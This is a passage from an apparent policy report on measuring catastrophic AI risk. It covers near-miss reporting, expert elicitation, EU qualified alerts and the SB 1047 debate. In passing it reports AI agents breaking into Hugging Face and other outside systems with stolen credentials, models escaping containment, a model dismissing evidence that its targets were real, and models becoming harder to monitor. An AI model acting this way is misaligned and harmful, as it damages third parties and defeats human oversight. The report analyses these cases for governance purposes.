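Counting uses instead of years gives a low upper bound on the risk per use, but not on the risk for next year. People have used these models billions of times, and after *N* uses without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk per use is about 3/*N*. If use doubles every year, next year will bring about as many uses as all previous years combined. Multiplying the bound by another *N* uses gives an upper bound of three expected catastrophes next year. That number is implausibly high, but the large number of past uses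 does not rule it out.

These calculations also overstate what the record shows, because they assume that the risk stays the same. Most of those four years of experience came from models weaker than today's. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate fell from 80% to 30% between closely related models, so an average would be wrong for both. The risk fell in that case, but a gain in hacking skill could raise it just as quickly.

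Near misses are more useful because there may be enough of them to measure before the next model arrives. If a developer records 50 serious ones in three months, the true average for a three-month period is probably between about 36 and 64, assuming they occur independently and the developer catches them all. That range is narrow enough for the developer to notice if the average doubles with the next model. The developer would still not know how many near misses there are for each catastrophe, so it could detect a change in risk more reliably than it could estimate the risk.

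### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Somebody has to report a near miss before others can learn from it, and people don't like to volunteer evidence against themselves. American aviation deals with this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before analysing them. According to *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, more than 10,000 reports now arrive in a typical month, and the total exceeds 2.3 million.

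A regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED* bars the FAA from using these reports to penalise anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. People who report a mistake can also escape a penalty if the FAA learns of it in some other way. The conditions listed by NASA (2021) include that they reported within ten days, have no violation on record from the previous five years, and have not shown themselves to be unqualified.

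Immunity changes the choice facing a pilot who has drifted off the assigned altitude. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out even if the pilot doesn't report it. Without immunity, reporting would raise that chance to near certainty, whereas a pilot with immunity can report and be protected from a penalty if the FAA finds out anyway. How many people would have reported without immunity cannot be determined from NASA's totals, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it would be surprising if there were none.

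Because the reports are voluntary, they can't give a rate either. An increase might mean more mistakes or more trust in the reporting system. The reports are useful for exposing hazards that nobody knew to look for, but measuring trends requires mandatory reports with fixed criteria, like those the NRC requires from nuclear power plants.

### GovAI's proposals

A September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara proposes requiring developers to report near misses as well as harm, and to include events during training, testing and internal use. Including those stages matters at least as much as including near misses, since the Hugging Face breach and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests. Developers can also count runs most easily in tests, so a regulator could ask for the number of runs along with the reported events.

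Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Both older systems separate their analysts from the people who issue permits and penalties. NASA is separate from the FAA, and the NRC's commissioners insisted that this kind of analysis stay independent of licensing. Anthropic's experience also supports independent investigation, because it suggests that even an honest company can misread its own incident when it hurries to publish. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and reported that Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. After a longer study, it concluded that Claude had dismissed considerable evidence that they were real, and that the company should not have made such strong claims.

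To encourage early and candid reports, the brief recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would shield companies that come forward. Aviation's version will need changes to work for AI. Removing the name from a report does little to hide its source when only a handful of companies could have written it. Hoefer adds that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, would be valuable to a plaintiff, and the FAA's promise covers only the FAA's own penalties. A safe harbor for AI would probably have to limit the use of near-miss reports in lawsuits as well. It should keep aviation's exceptions for accidents and crimes, so that a company that injures someone can't gain protection just by filing a report.

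A reporting requirement need not overwhelm regulators. The tens of thousands of episodes in the Axios story built up over several months, about as fast as NASA receives aviation reports. The NRC manages its reports by screening them. In 2024 it received 165 event reports, set aside 141 after a first check against written criteria, and analysed the other 24. An AI regulator could require full reports only for break-ins to outside systems and accept a monthly total, with the number of runs, for everything else.

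The NRC's criteria work because engineers know which faults can lead to a meltdown, and AI developers lack comparable knowledge about their systems. The American guidance on AI incidents calls for developers to set up severity scores but leaves a common scoring system to future work, so the first screeners would sometimes reject reports that matter. They could limit the damage by storing the reports they reject and checking a random sample of them each year. Kara also proposes specifying which data developers must preserve, which would make those checks possible.

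Open models are a harder problem because once people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer no longer sees what it does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should therefore extend along the whole supply chain, to the businesses that build and run agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

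Reports from hosting companies, businesses and victims would fill part of the gap. But a criminal who runs a model at home will not report anything, and a victim may not be able to tell which model carried out the attack, or whether one was involved. Kara calls for more reliable ways to trace agents. These would help with models that developers host themselves, but someone who controls a downloaded model can remove many kinds of identifying marks.

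A regulator should still collect just as much incident data from developers who can see how their models are used, but it should publish figures for hosted and downloadable models separately. If attackers moved from hosted models to downloadable ones, reported incidents would fall even though the danger had not.

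## Expert judgment

Nobody can convert a count of near misses into a probability of catastrophe, so *p* in the earlier formula has to come from someone's judgement. The nuclear industry has long used expert elicitation to collect such judgements because the worst reactor failures are too rare to leave a useful record.

### How an elicitation works

Questions to experts need to specify an event that anyone could later check, such as a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. If a regulator asks ten specialists whether AI will soon cause a biological disaster, some will think of next year and others of 2050, some of a laboratory accident and others of a pandemic, so nobody can compare their answers.

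The panel should include people who know different things. Virologists know how experiments fail, and security analysts know more about who might attempt an attack. Many studies add superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

Even a clear question may be too big to answer directly. The organiser can split it into parts: how many groups will try, how likely each is to succeed with and without a model, and how many people a successful attempt would kill. This also helps show where experts disagree, since two people who agree about laboratory skill may differ about how many terrorists there are.

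*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first make private estimates so that they can't copy the most senior member. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. They then compare reasons and revise their estimates privately, without having to agree.

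The organiser then has to combine the answers, and the choice of method can affect the result more than the panel's discussion does. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%. With the 1% threshold from the earlier example, the safeguards are worth buying if the organiser uses the mean, but not if they use the median. The mean is the right figure for expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be right, but here it depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate. The median is harder for one expert to distort, but it would still be 0.3% if the highest estimate were 90%.

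### Should better forecasters count for more?

An organiser can also test the experts on questions that the organiser knows the answers to but they don't, and give more weight to the experts who do well. A common score is the squared error. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. For example, three experts might answer ten test questions, with each expert's weight proportional to one divided by their average squared error.

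| Expert | Average squared error | Weight | Estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.05 | 57% | 0.2% |
| Ben | 0.10 | 29% | 0.5% |
| Carla | 0.20 | 14% | 5% |

With equal weights the combined estimate is 1.9%. Weighting by accuracy reduces it to 0.97%, just below the threshold.

But ten questions are too few to rely on. Suppose Carla gave one event a 90% chance, the other two gave it 50%, and it did not happen. If it had happened, Carla's average error would have been 0.12, the others' scores would not have changed, and the weighted estimate would have been 1.3%. The regulator's decision would depend on one quiz question. Equal weighting ignores real differences in skill, but it avoids this problem and is harder to manipulate through the choice of questions.

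The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar comparison with real data. It ranked 77 forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers, most of them closely related to the Active Site laboratory trial. The median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the most accurate fifth. This difference is small compared with the spread across the whole group, where the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

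### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's main study of this danger, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability.

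| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, since 1.2% of 100,000 is 1,200. The safeguards were closed model weights, protection against jailbreaks, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. They cut the estimate by 68%, which is a rough value for *r*. Few other sources give any number for *r*, but this value assumes all three measures are in place.

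These conditional estimates may reflect more than the effect of the ability itself. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would probably also be improving quickly in other ways, and experts may have raised their estimates partly for that reason. Restricting that one ability might then reduce risk by less than the table suggests.

The experts were also wrong about timing by years. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, which was strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

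By the panel's reasoning, the estimate for 2028 should then have been about 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed the 77 forecasters, a different group, their median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the virology test was a weaker sign of danger than the first panel had assumed, or perhaps people give higher estimates when asked to imagine a specific threat. Once o3's test result was known, a 1% tripwire would have been crossed according to one study but not the other.

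### Errors in both directions

Specialists underestimated how well AI models would do on written tests but overestimated how much the models would help people in the laboratory, so a regulator cannot correct expert forecasts simply by raising them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 forecasters to predict what share of novices using AI would complete the three core laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial. The median answer was 27%, about five times the true figure.

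Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. Virologists may have done worse because they find it hard to remember being beginners.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change is reasonable, because the trial covered one step towards an attack by one kind of attacker. Estimates also became much closer together. That could reflect learning, but the forecasters had also seen one another's numbers, and moving towards the group's average would narrow the spread even if they had learned nothing.

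### Specialists against generalists

Discussion does not always lead people to agree. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) lists the tournament's median forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population.

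| By the end of | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

The gap was wider for AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Specialists may give higher estimates because they know of dangers that generalists have missed. They may also have chosen their field because they already thought the danger was large. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports one exception to the pattern. Superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than specialists for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, 1% against 0.85%, so the specialists were not more pessimistic about everything. But only 14 specialists answered the biological questions, and the organisers had recruited some of the tournament's specialists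 because they studied catastrophic risks.

Neither group's record is good enough to justify letting it overrule the other. In the tournament, superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025, so the specialists were less wrong on that question, although the superforecasters were less wrong about novices in the laboratory.

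In the 2028 epidemic study, the two groups gave similar answers. The fivefold gap in the tournament may therefore be partly due to its particular questions and its small number of specialists.

### Wording, and who picks the panel

Small changes in wording can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

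Readers can also misunderstand a clear question. The institute's "human-caused" outbreaks include accidental laboratory leaks, so its 0.3% is not an estimate of the risk from terrorism, let alone AI-assisted terrorism. A regulator who used that figure as *p* in the formula would count many deaths that no AI safeguard could prevent.

The choice of panel can affect the result as much as the wording. Some of the 46 experts in the epidemic study came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which presumably attract people who worry about the combination. Superforecasters gave similar answers, which suggests that this did not distort the result much. A developer has a stronger motive to choose a panel likely to give the answer it wants. OpenAI, for example, surveyed 14 outside experts when it set cut-offs for its most severe biological threshold. They may have been an excellent group, but a company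 that can choose whom to ask and whether to publish the answers can get a convenient number even if no one lies.

### Experts' estimates in models of cyber risk

Researchers have begun to build expert estimates into larger models of hacking, where more data exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with scenarios in which attackers use little or no AI, and estimates the risk in each from past cases and threat intelligence. It then links each part of a scenario to a measure of AI ability, such as a benchmark score, and estimates how the risk changes as that ability grows.

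A simple version with invented numbers has four factors. If 100 groups each make five attacks a year, 2% succeed and a success does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is

100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million.

If AI raises the attacks per group to eight and the success rate to 3%, the loss becomes $24 million. Experts give a range for each factor, so the researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the loss. This produces a spread of possible losses instead of one figure.

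In the companion methodology paper, experts estimate each factor in a risk model at five levels of AI ability, and a model may have tens of factors. With 20 factors and two rounds, each expert would have to give 200 answers. Nine cybersecurity experts did this kind of work for one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers had language models stand in for the panel, and one human expert checked all the resulting uplift values for plausibility.

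A model like this is much easier to criticise than a bare probability. Anyone who thinks 3% is too high can change it and see how the total changes. But the simulation only carries through the uncertainty that experts report. If they overestimate all four factors by half, the result will be about five times too high and may lie far outside the reported range. This is a realistic worry because the forecasters in the Active Site study mostly erred in the same direction. The links to benchmarks are also guesses, and the virology test score rose years early without a matching rise in people's estimates of the danger.

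### Does a good record carry over to catastrophes?

Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years. A good record on these questions shows useful habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened and revising forecasts in small steps. These habits should also help with forecasting rare disasters, but hardly anyone can test this.

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a large epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic favours the lower estimate by a ratio of 0.997 to 0.985, or about 1.01 to 1. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take nearly 250 such years. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but a tripwire is meant to prompt action before an epidemic happens.

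The best substitute is to score forecasters on the steps that lead to a disaster, as the institute did with the laboratory trial. Forecasters who repeatedly misjudge what novices can do deserve less trust on bioterrorism. But someone who predicts laboratory results well could still be unable to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic.

AI forecasters face the same limit. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, Wilson reported that ten professional forecasters had beaten the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Bots are cheap enough that a whole elicitation could be repeated each time a developer finishes a model, which would help with forecasts that go out of date in months. But the tie was on questions from May to August 2026, and bots trained on much the same text may not give independent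 opinions. There is also a conflict of interest in asking a company's model how dangerous that company's models are.

### The EU's qualified alerts

European law lets experts trigger an official response on the basis of suspicion. Under the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 90*, the scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

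"Reason to suspect" is a low evidentiary standard, close to the "some basis for suspicion" that makes a drug's side effect a potential risk. "Concrete identifiable" makes the standard somewhat harder to meet. A general fear that a model is too capable would probably fail, while a description of how the model could lead to an attack on European hospitals should pass. The text does not require a probability or a minimum level of harm, and nobody needs to have been hurt. An alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

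Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members of the scientific panel can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 of the current 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, not counting time spent waiting for information it has requested. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists those powers as requesting documents, evaluating the model and requesting measures from the provider.

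An alert obliges the AI Office to decide whether to act. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The office can close an alert without taking action. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information, but not when it closes an alert.

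Majority voting can also miss a low-probability danger, as the "more likely than not" test does when opinion is skewed. If 25 members put the chance of a disaster at 10% and the other 35 put it near zero, the average is about 4%, but the alert fails if the 35 vote against it. Members could avoid this by voting on whether there is reason to suspect a risk instead of on whether they personally expect harm. A thoughtful sceptic might accept that there is reason to suspect one. Publishing members' individual probabilities with the alert would also help.

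The panel's membership gives it some protection against capture. Experts cannot be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare their interests publicly. Most work in universities, according to the European Commission. Members such as Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage have published a great deal about the dangers of frontier AI. The panel needs people who have studied these dangers, though a company that is the subject of an alert might call their published work a sign of bias.

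Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained full investigative powers. But it didn't appoint the panel that issues them until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that year.

No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026, but the panel has still had some influence. After a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, it contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission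 also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

An alert would have added little in that case, since the AI Office already knew about the break-ins and had begun to act. An alert would matter more if the experts noticed a danger that the office had missed or was reluctant to pursue.

### Is a panel's probability enough?

The best argument for acting on a panel's estimate of the probability of serious harm is that a regulator has to assume some probability anyway. A regulator that leaves a model alone because nobody has proved it dangerous is acting as if that probability were below the threshold for intervening. A panel at least makes the assumption public and gives reasons that others can challenge.

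However, an expert's opinion is hard to refute. When the US government acted on a reported jailbreak of Fable, Anthropic could run the same tasks on other models and publish the results. If a panel puts the risk at 2%, a company has no comparable test to repeat. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast, and reporting only the panel's median estimate can hide that completely. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Virologists can estimate the chance of an epidemic, but they have no special authority over what chance society should accept in return for a useful technology.

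Much of this disagreement goes away once people specify the proposed action. A reasoned suspicion from 31 experts is more than enough to justify demanding documents or testing a model, but it doesn't justify withdrawing a model for months unless tests or incidents support the suspicion.

For actions in between, the spread of estimates is more useful than the median. In the 2028 outbreak survey, three-quarters of forecasters gave at least 0.005%. A cheap precaution that is worth taking at a probability of 0.001% is therefore justified on most forecasters' estimates, including those of many sceptics. A precaution worth taking only above 1% is justified only if the most worried quarter are right, and a regulator should ask why they are worried before imposing it. The regulator should also decide who takes part, how the questions are worded and how the answers will be combined before anyone gives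 an estimate, because each of these choices can move the result across the threshold.

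## The dispute over how much proof to demand before acting

In August 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress from California took the unusual step of asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto a state bill. The bill, SB 1047, would have been the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that it was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Less than two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said the critics had been wrong.

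### The reasons given in 2024

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

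Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted hypothetical dangers with "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, and saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or new weapons. She pointed out that nobody had developed standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, so companies would be liable under guidance that did not exist. After legislators amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still found no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They thought the government could better prevent biological and chemical attacks by controlling the physical tools that attackers need.

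The lack of tests was the better objection, because it holds even if the danger is real. But without tests, a developer also can't be confident that its model is safe.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that the risks were well documented. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological and chemical weapons as potential threats from their own models, and a specialist who had tested one model intensively said such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. Wiener wrote that legislators would never legislate if they waited for standards to become completely clear. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum". Neither Lofgren nor Wiener persuaded the other, which is unsurprising because Lofgren was asking for evidence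 of harm and Wiener was offering evidence of hazard.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", and he thought SB 1047 targeted the wrong models. It covered only the most expensive ones, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. The Office of Senator Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true of a law that is strict about the wrong models. A year later, though, Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but uses the same compute threshold.

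### Would SB 1047 have covered the breaches?

Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026 that SB 1047 would have covered the breach of Hugging Face. He is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it. The bill defined safety incidents much as New York's original RAISE Act did, so autonomous action or a failure of controls could count without an injury. It also had no exception for tests. The bill would have applied only if the internal model mainly responsible exceeded the compute and cost thresholds or was derived from a model that did. That seems likely for a leading developer's research model.

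An incident counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued, as with SB 53, that the breach only revealed an existing risk. The more natural reading is that hundreds of agents with stolen credentials did increase the risk of serious damage while they were on another company's servers. Anthropic's break-ins fit less well, because its testers had told the models to attack something. The clause on failed controls might still have covered them, since a faulty set-up had connected the tests to the internet.

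But a report on the breach might not have changed much. OpenAI traced the breach on 20 July and announced it the next day, two days before a 72-hour deadline would have expired. A report on the earlier warning signs would have been more useful. Staff confirmed on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server, so a report on that would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI would have had to recognise that the event raised the risk of a catastrophe, and its decision to restart the tests on 7 July suggests it may not have.

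Some of the bill's stricter duties would not have applied. Developers did not have to assess a model for critical harms, or withhold it if the risk was unreasonable, until they were about to use it for something other than training or reasonable evaluation. The bill did require reasonable care from the start of training, and an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests. If the attorney general had proved a violation that harmed property, the civil penalty for a first offence could not have exceeded 10% of the cost of the model's training compute. That is about $14 million for a model at the compute threshold, which would cost about $140 million to train by the earlier estimate. The evidence therefore supports Wiener's claim that the bill would have covered the breach, but does not show that the bill would have prevented it.

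His broader claim that "we were right, and the critics were wrong" is also only partly true. The breach refutes anyone who called loss of control science fiction, but not Lofgren's point about mass casualties, since nobody was hurt.

Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Most of the others declined to comment or did not respond. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the breach. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, now supports a strong federal regulator and points to Khanna's proposed legislation. He still opposes broad federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Khanna and Wiener now seem to disagree more about which government should act than about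 whether there is enough evidence.

### How a high bar can hide a danger

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote Lofgren and Newsom as part of a wider movement for "evidence-based" AI policy. Casper and colleagues also want policymakers to use evidence, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting leads to systematic neglect of certain risks.

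Their argument starts from the premise that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. The events of 2026 strongly support this premise, since outside researchers had to discover what OpenAI's agents did to RubyGems and the German wiki.

Another premise is that some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. Regulators who act only on the best-measured harms will miss this subtler bias.

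Harms without a precedent are even harder to study. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%, by the calculation used earlier for red-teaming. But engineers had warned before the final launch that cold weather could make the rocket's seals fail. Managers discounted that warning, so *Challenger* is only partly an example of missing evidence.

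Casper and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI produce much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That stake is a reason to distrust the evidence, but it could lead researchers to overstate risks as well as understate them. A company may gain from exaggerating how powerful its models are, and the careers of researchers who specialise in catastrophic risks depend on those risks seeming important.

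Casper and colleagues draw a fairly modest conclusion from these premises. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as incident reporting and independent risk assessments, because these produce the missing evidence with little burden.

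SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk was substantive, while its requirements for audits, test records and incident reports were mostly procedural. Lofgren's objection about evidence therefore had some force against the ban but very little against the other requirements. She and Eshoo partly accepted this, since they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and praised its public reporting requirements.

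### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often used calls for more proof to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess which come from debates about AI. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a letter from Lofgren and her colleagues about SB 1047.

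The resemblance is uncomfortable, but similar wording does not make the arguments equally bad. By 1965 the evidence against smoking was strong. Bommasani and colleagues describe robust studies from the 1950s, including a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Regulators who judged this evidence honestly could have met a demanding standard of proof.

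People have also been right to ask for more evidence. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because high doses gave rats bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. It removed the label requirement in 2000, after scientists found that saccharin caused tumours in rats in a way that did not apply to people.

Fossil fuels are a closer match, because their worst harms were still in the future. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later predicted warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. These were predictions rather than records of damage, which helps Casper and colleagues' case. But they rested on well-understood physics and a measured rise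 in carbon dioxide, and AI has no comparable theory.

Both histories are therefore much better arguments for making companies disclose what they know than for acting on weak evidence. If lawmakers in 2024 had read every document inside the AI companies, they might have found worrying test results, but presumably nothing like the tobacco industry's proof that its product was killing people. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. The AI industry is not united behind delay either. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before calling for a stronger version.

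### The case for waiting

Opponents of early action make a serious argument that people can imagine any number of disasters, and guarding against them all could justify enormous spending. Suppose someone describes a way for AI to do $100 trillion of damage and puts the yearly chance at one in a million. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a precaution that halves it is worth up to $50 million a year. Ten thousand such stories, each needing its own precaution, would justify spending $500 billion a year. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, so the estimates don't limit the spending. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, reject such estimates for advanced AI altogether because there are no past data to calibrate them.

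Precaution can also harm people. When the US government's order took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, trusted partners that used Mythos 5 to defend their software lost access to it for two weeks. If an attacker exploited a flaw that the model would have found in that time, the people harmed would never learn that the order had contributed. Lofgren made a related point about rules that discourage companies from releasing open models, which smaller companies rely on.

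Early rules may also regulate the wrong thing. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice objected that the bill regulated model development instead of misuse. The bill's measure of model size also started to become outdated almost immediately. Bommasani and colleagues report that much of the progress in the nine months after the veto came from using more computing power to answer each question, which a training compute threshold does not count. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum cost could have changed only with inflation.

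But a lack of rules can also become permanent. Researchers were writing about computer security flaws in the 1970s, when the internet was still a small government project. In 1988 a graduate student lost control of a program he had written, and it compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but left the underlying design alone, and commercial networks then inherited its weaknesses.

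Critics often direct these arguments at the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with comparing costs and expected losses, as the earlier formula does. A stronger version would stop an activity until someone showed it was safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong version forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too.

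The case for waiting refutes the strong version but only slightly weakens the Rio version. It shows that regulators need some test for which unproven dangers deserve attention, but not that the test should be whether the harm has already happened.

### Gathering evidence first

Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position. Because the evidence is limited, they want governments to adopt policies that produce more of it, such as disclosure requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and reporting of harm from models in use. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future findings to policy responses.

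The newsletter Transformer noted that this blueprint closely resembled the if-then commitments AI companies were already making. With such commitments, people who disagree about whether a danger is coming can still agree on what to do if it appears. Casper and colleagues thought the proposal was too vague because nobody could tell when researchers had completed such a blueprint.

Evidence can arrive quickly. Between publishing a draft of their report in March 2025 and the final version in June, Bommasani and colleagues saw growing evidence that models contribute to the risks of weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

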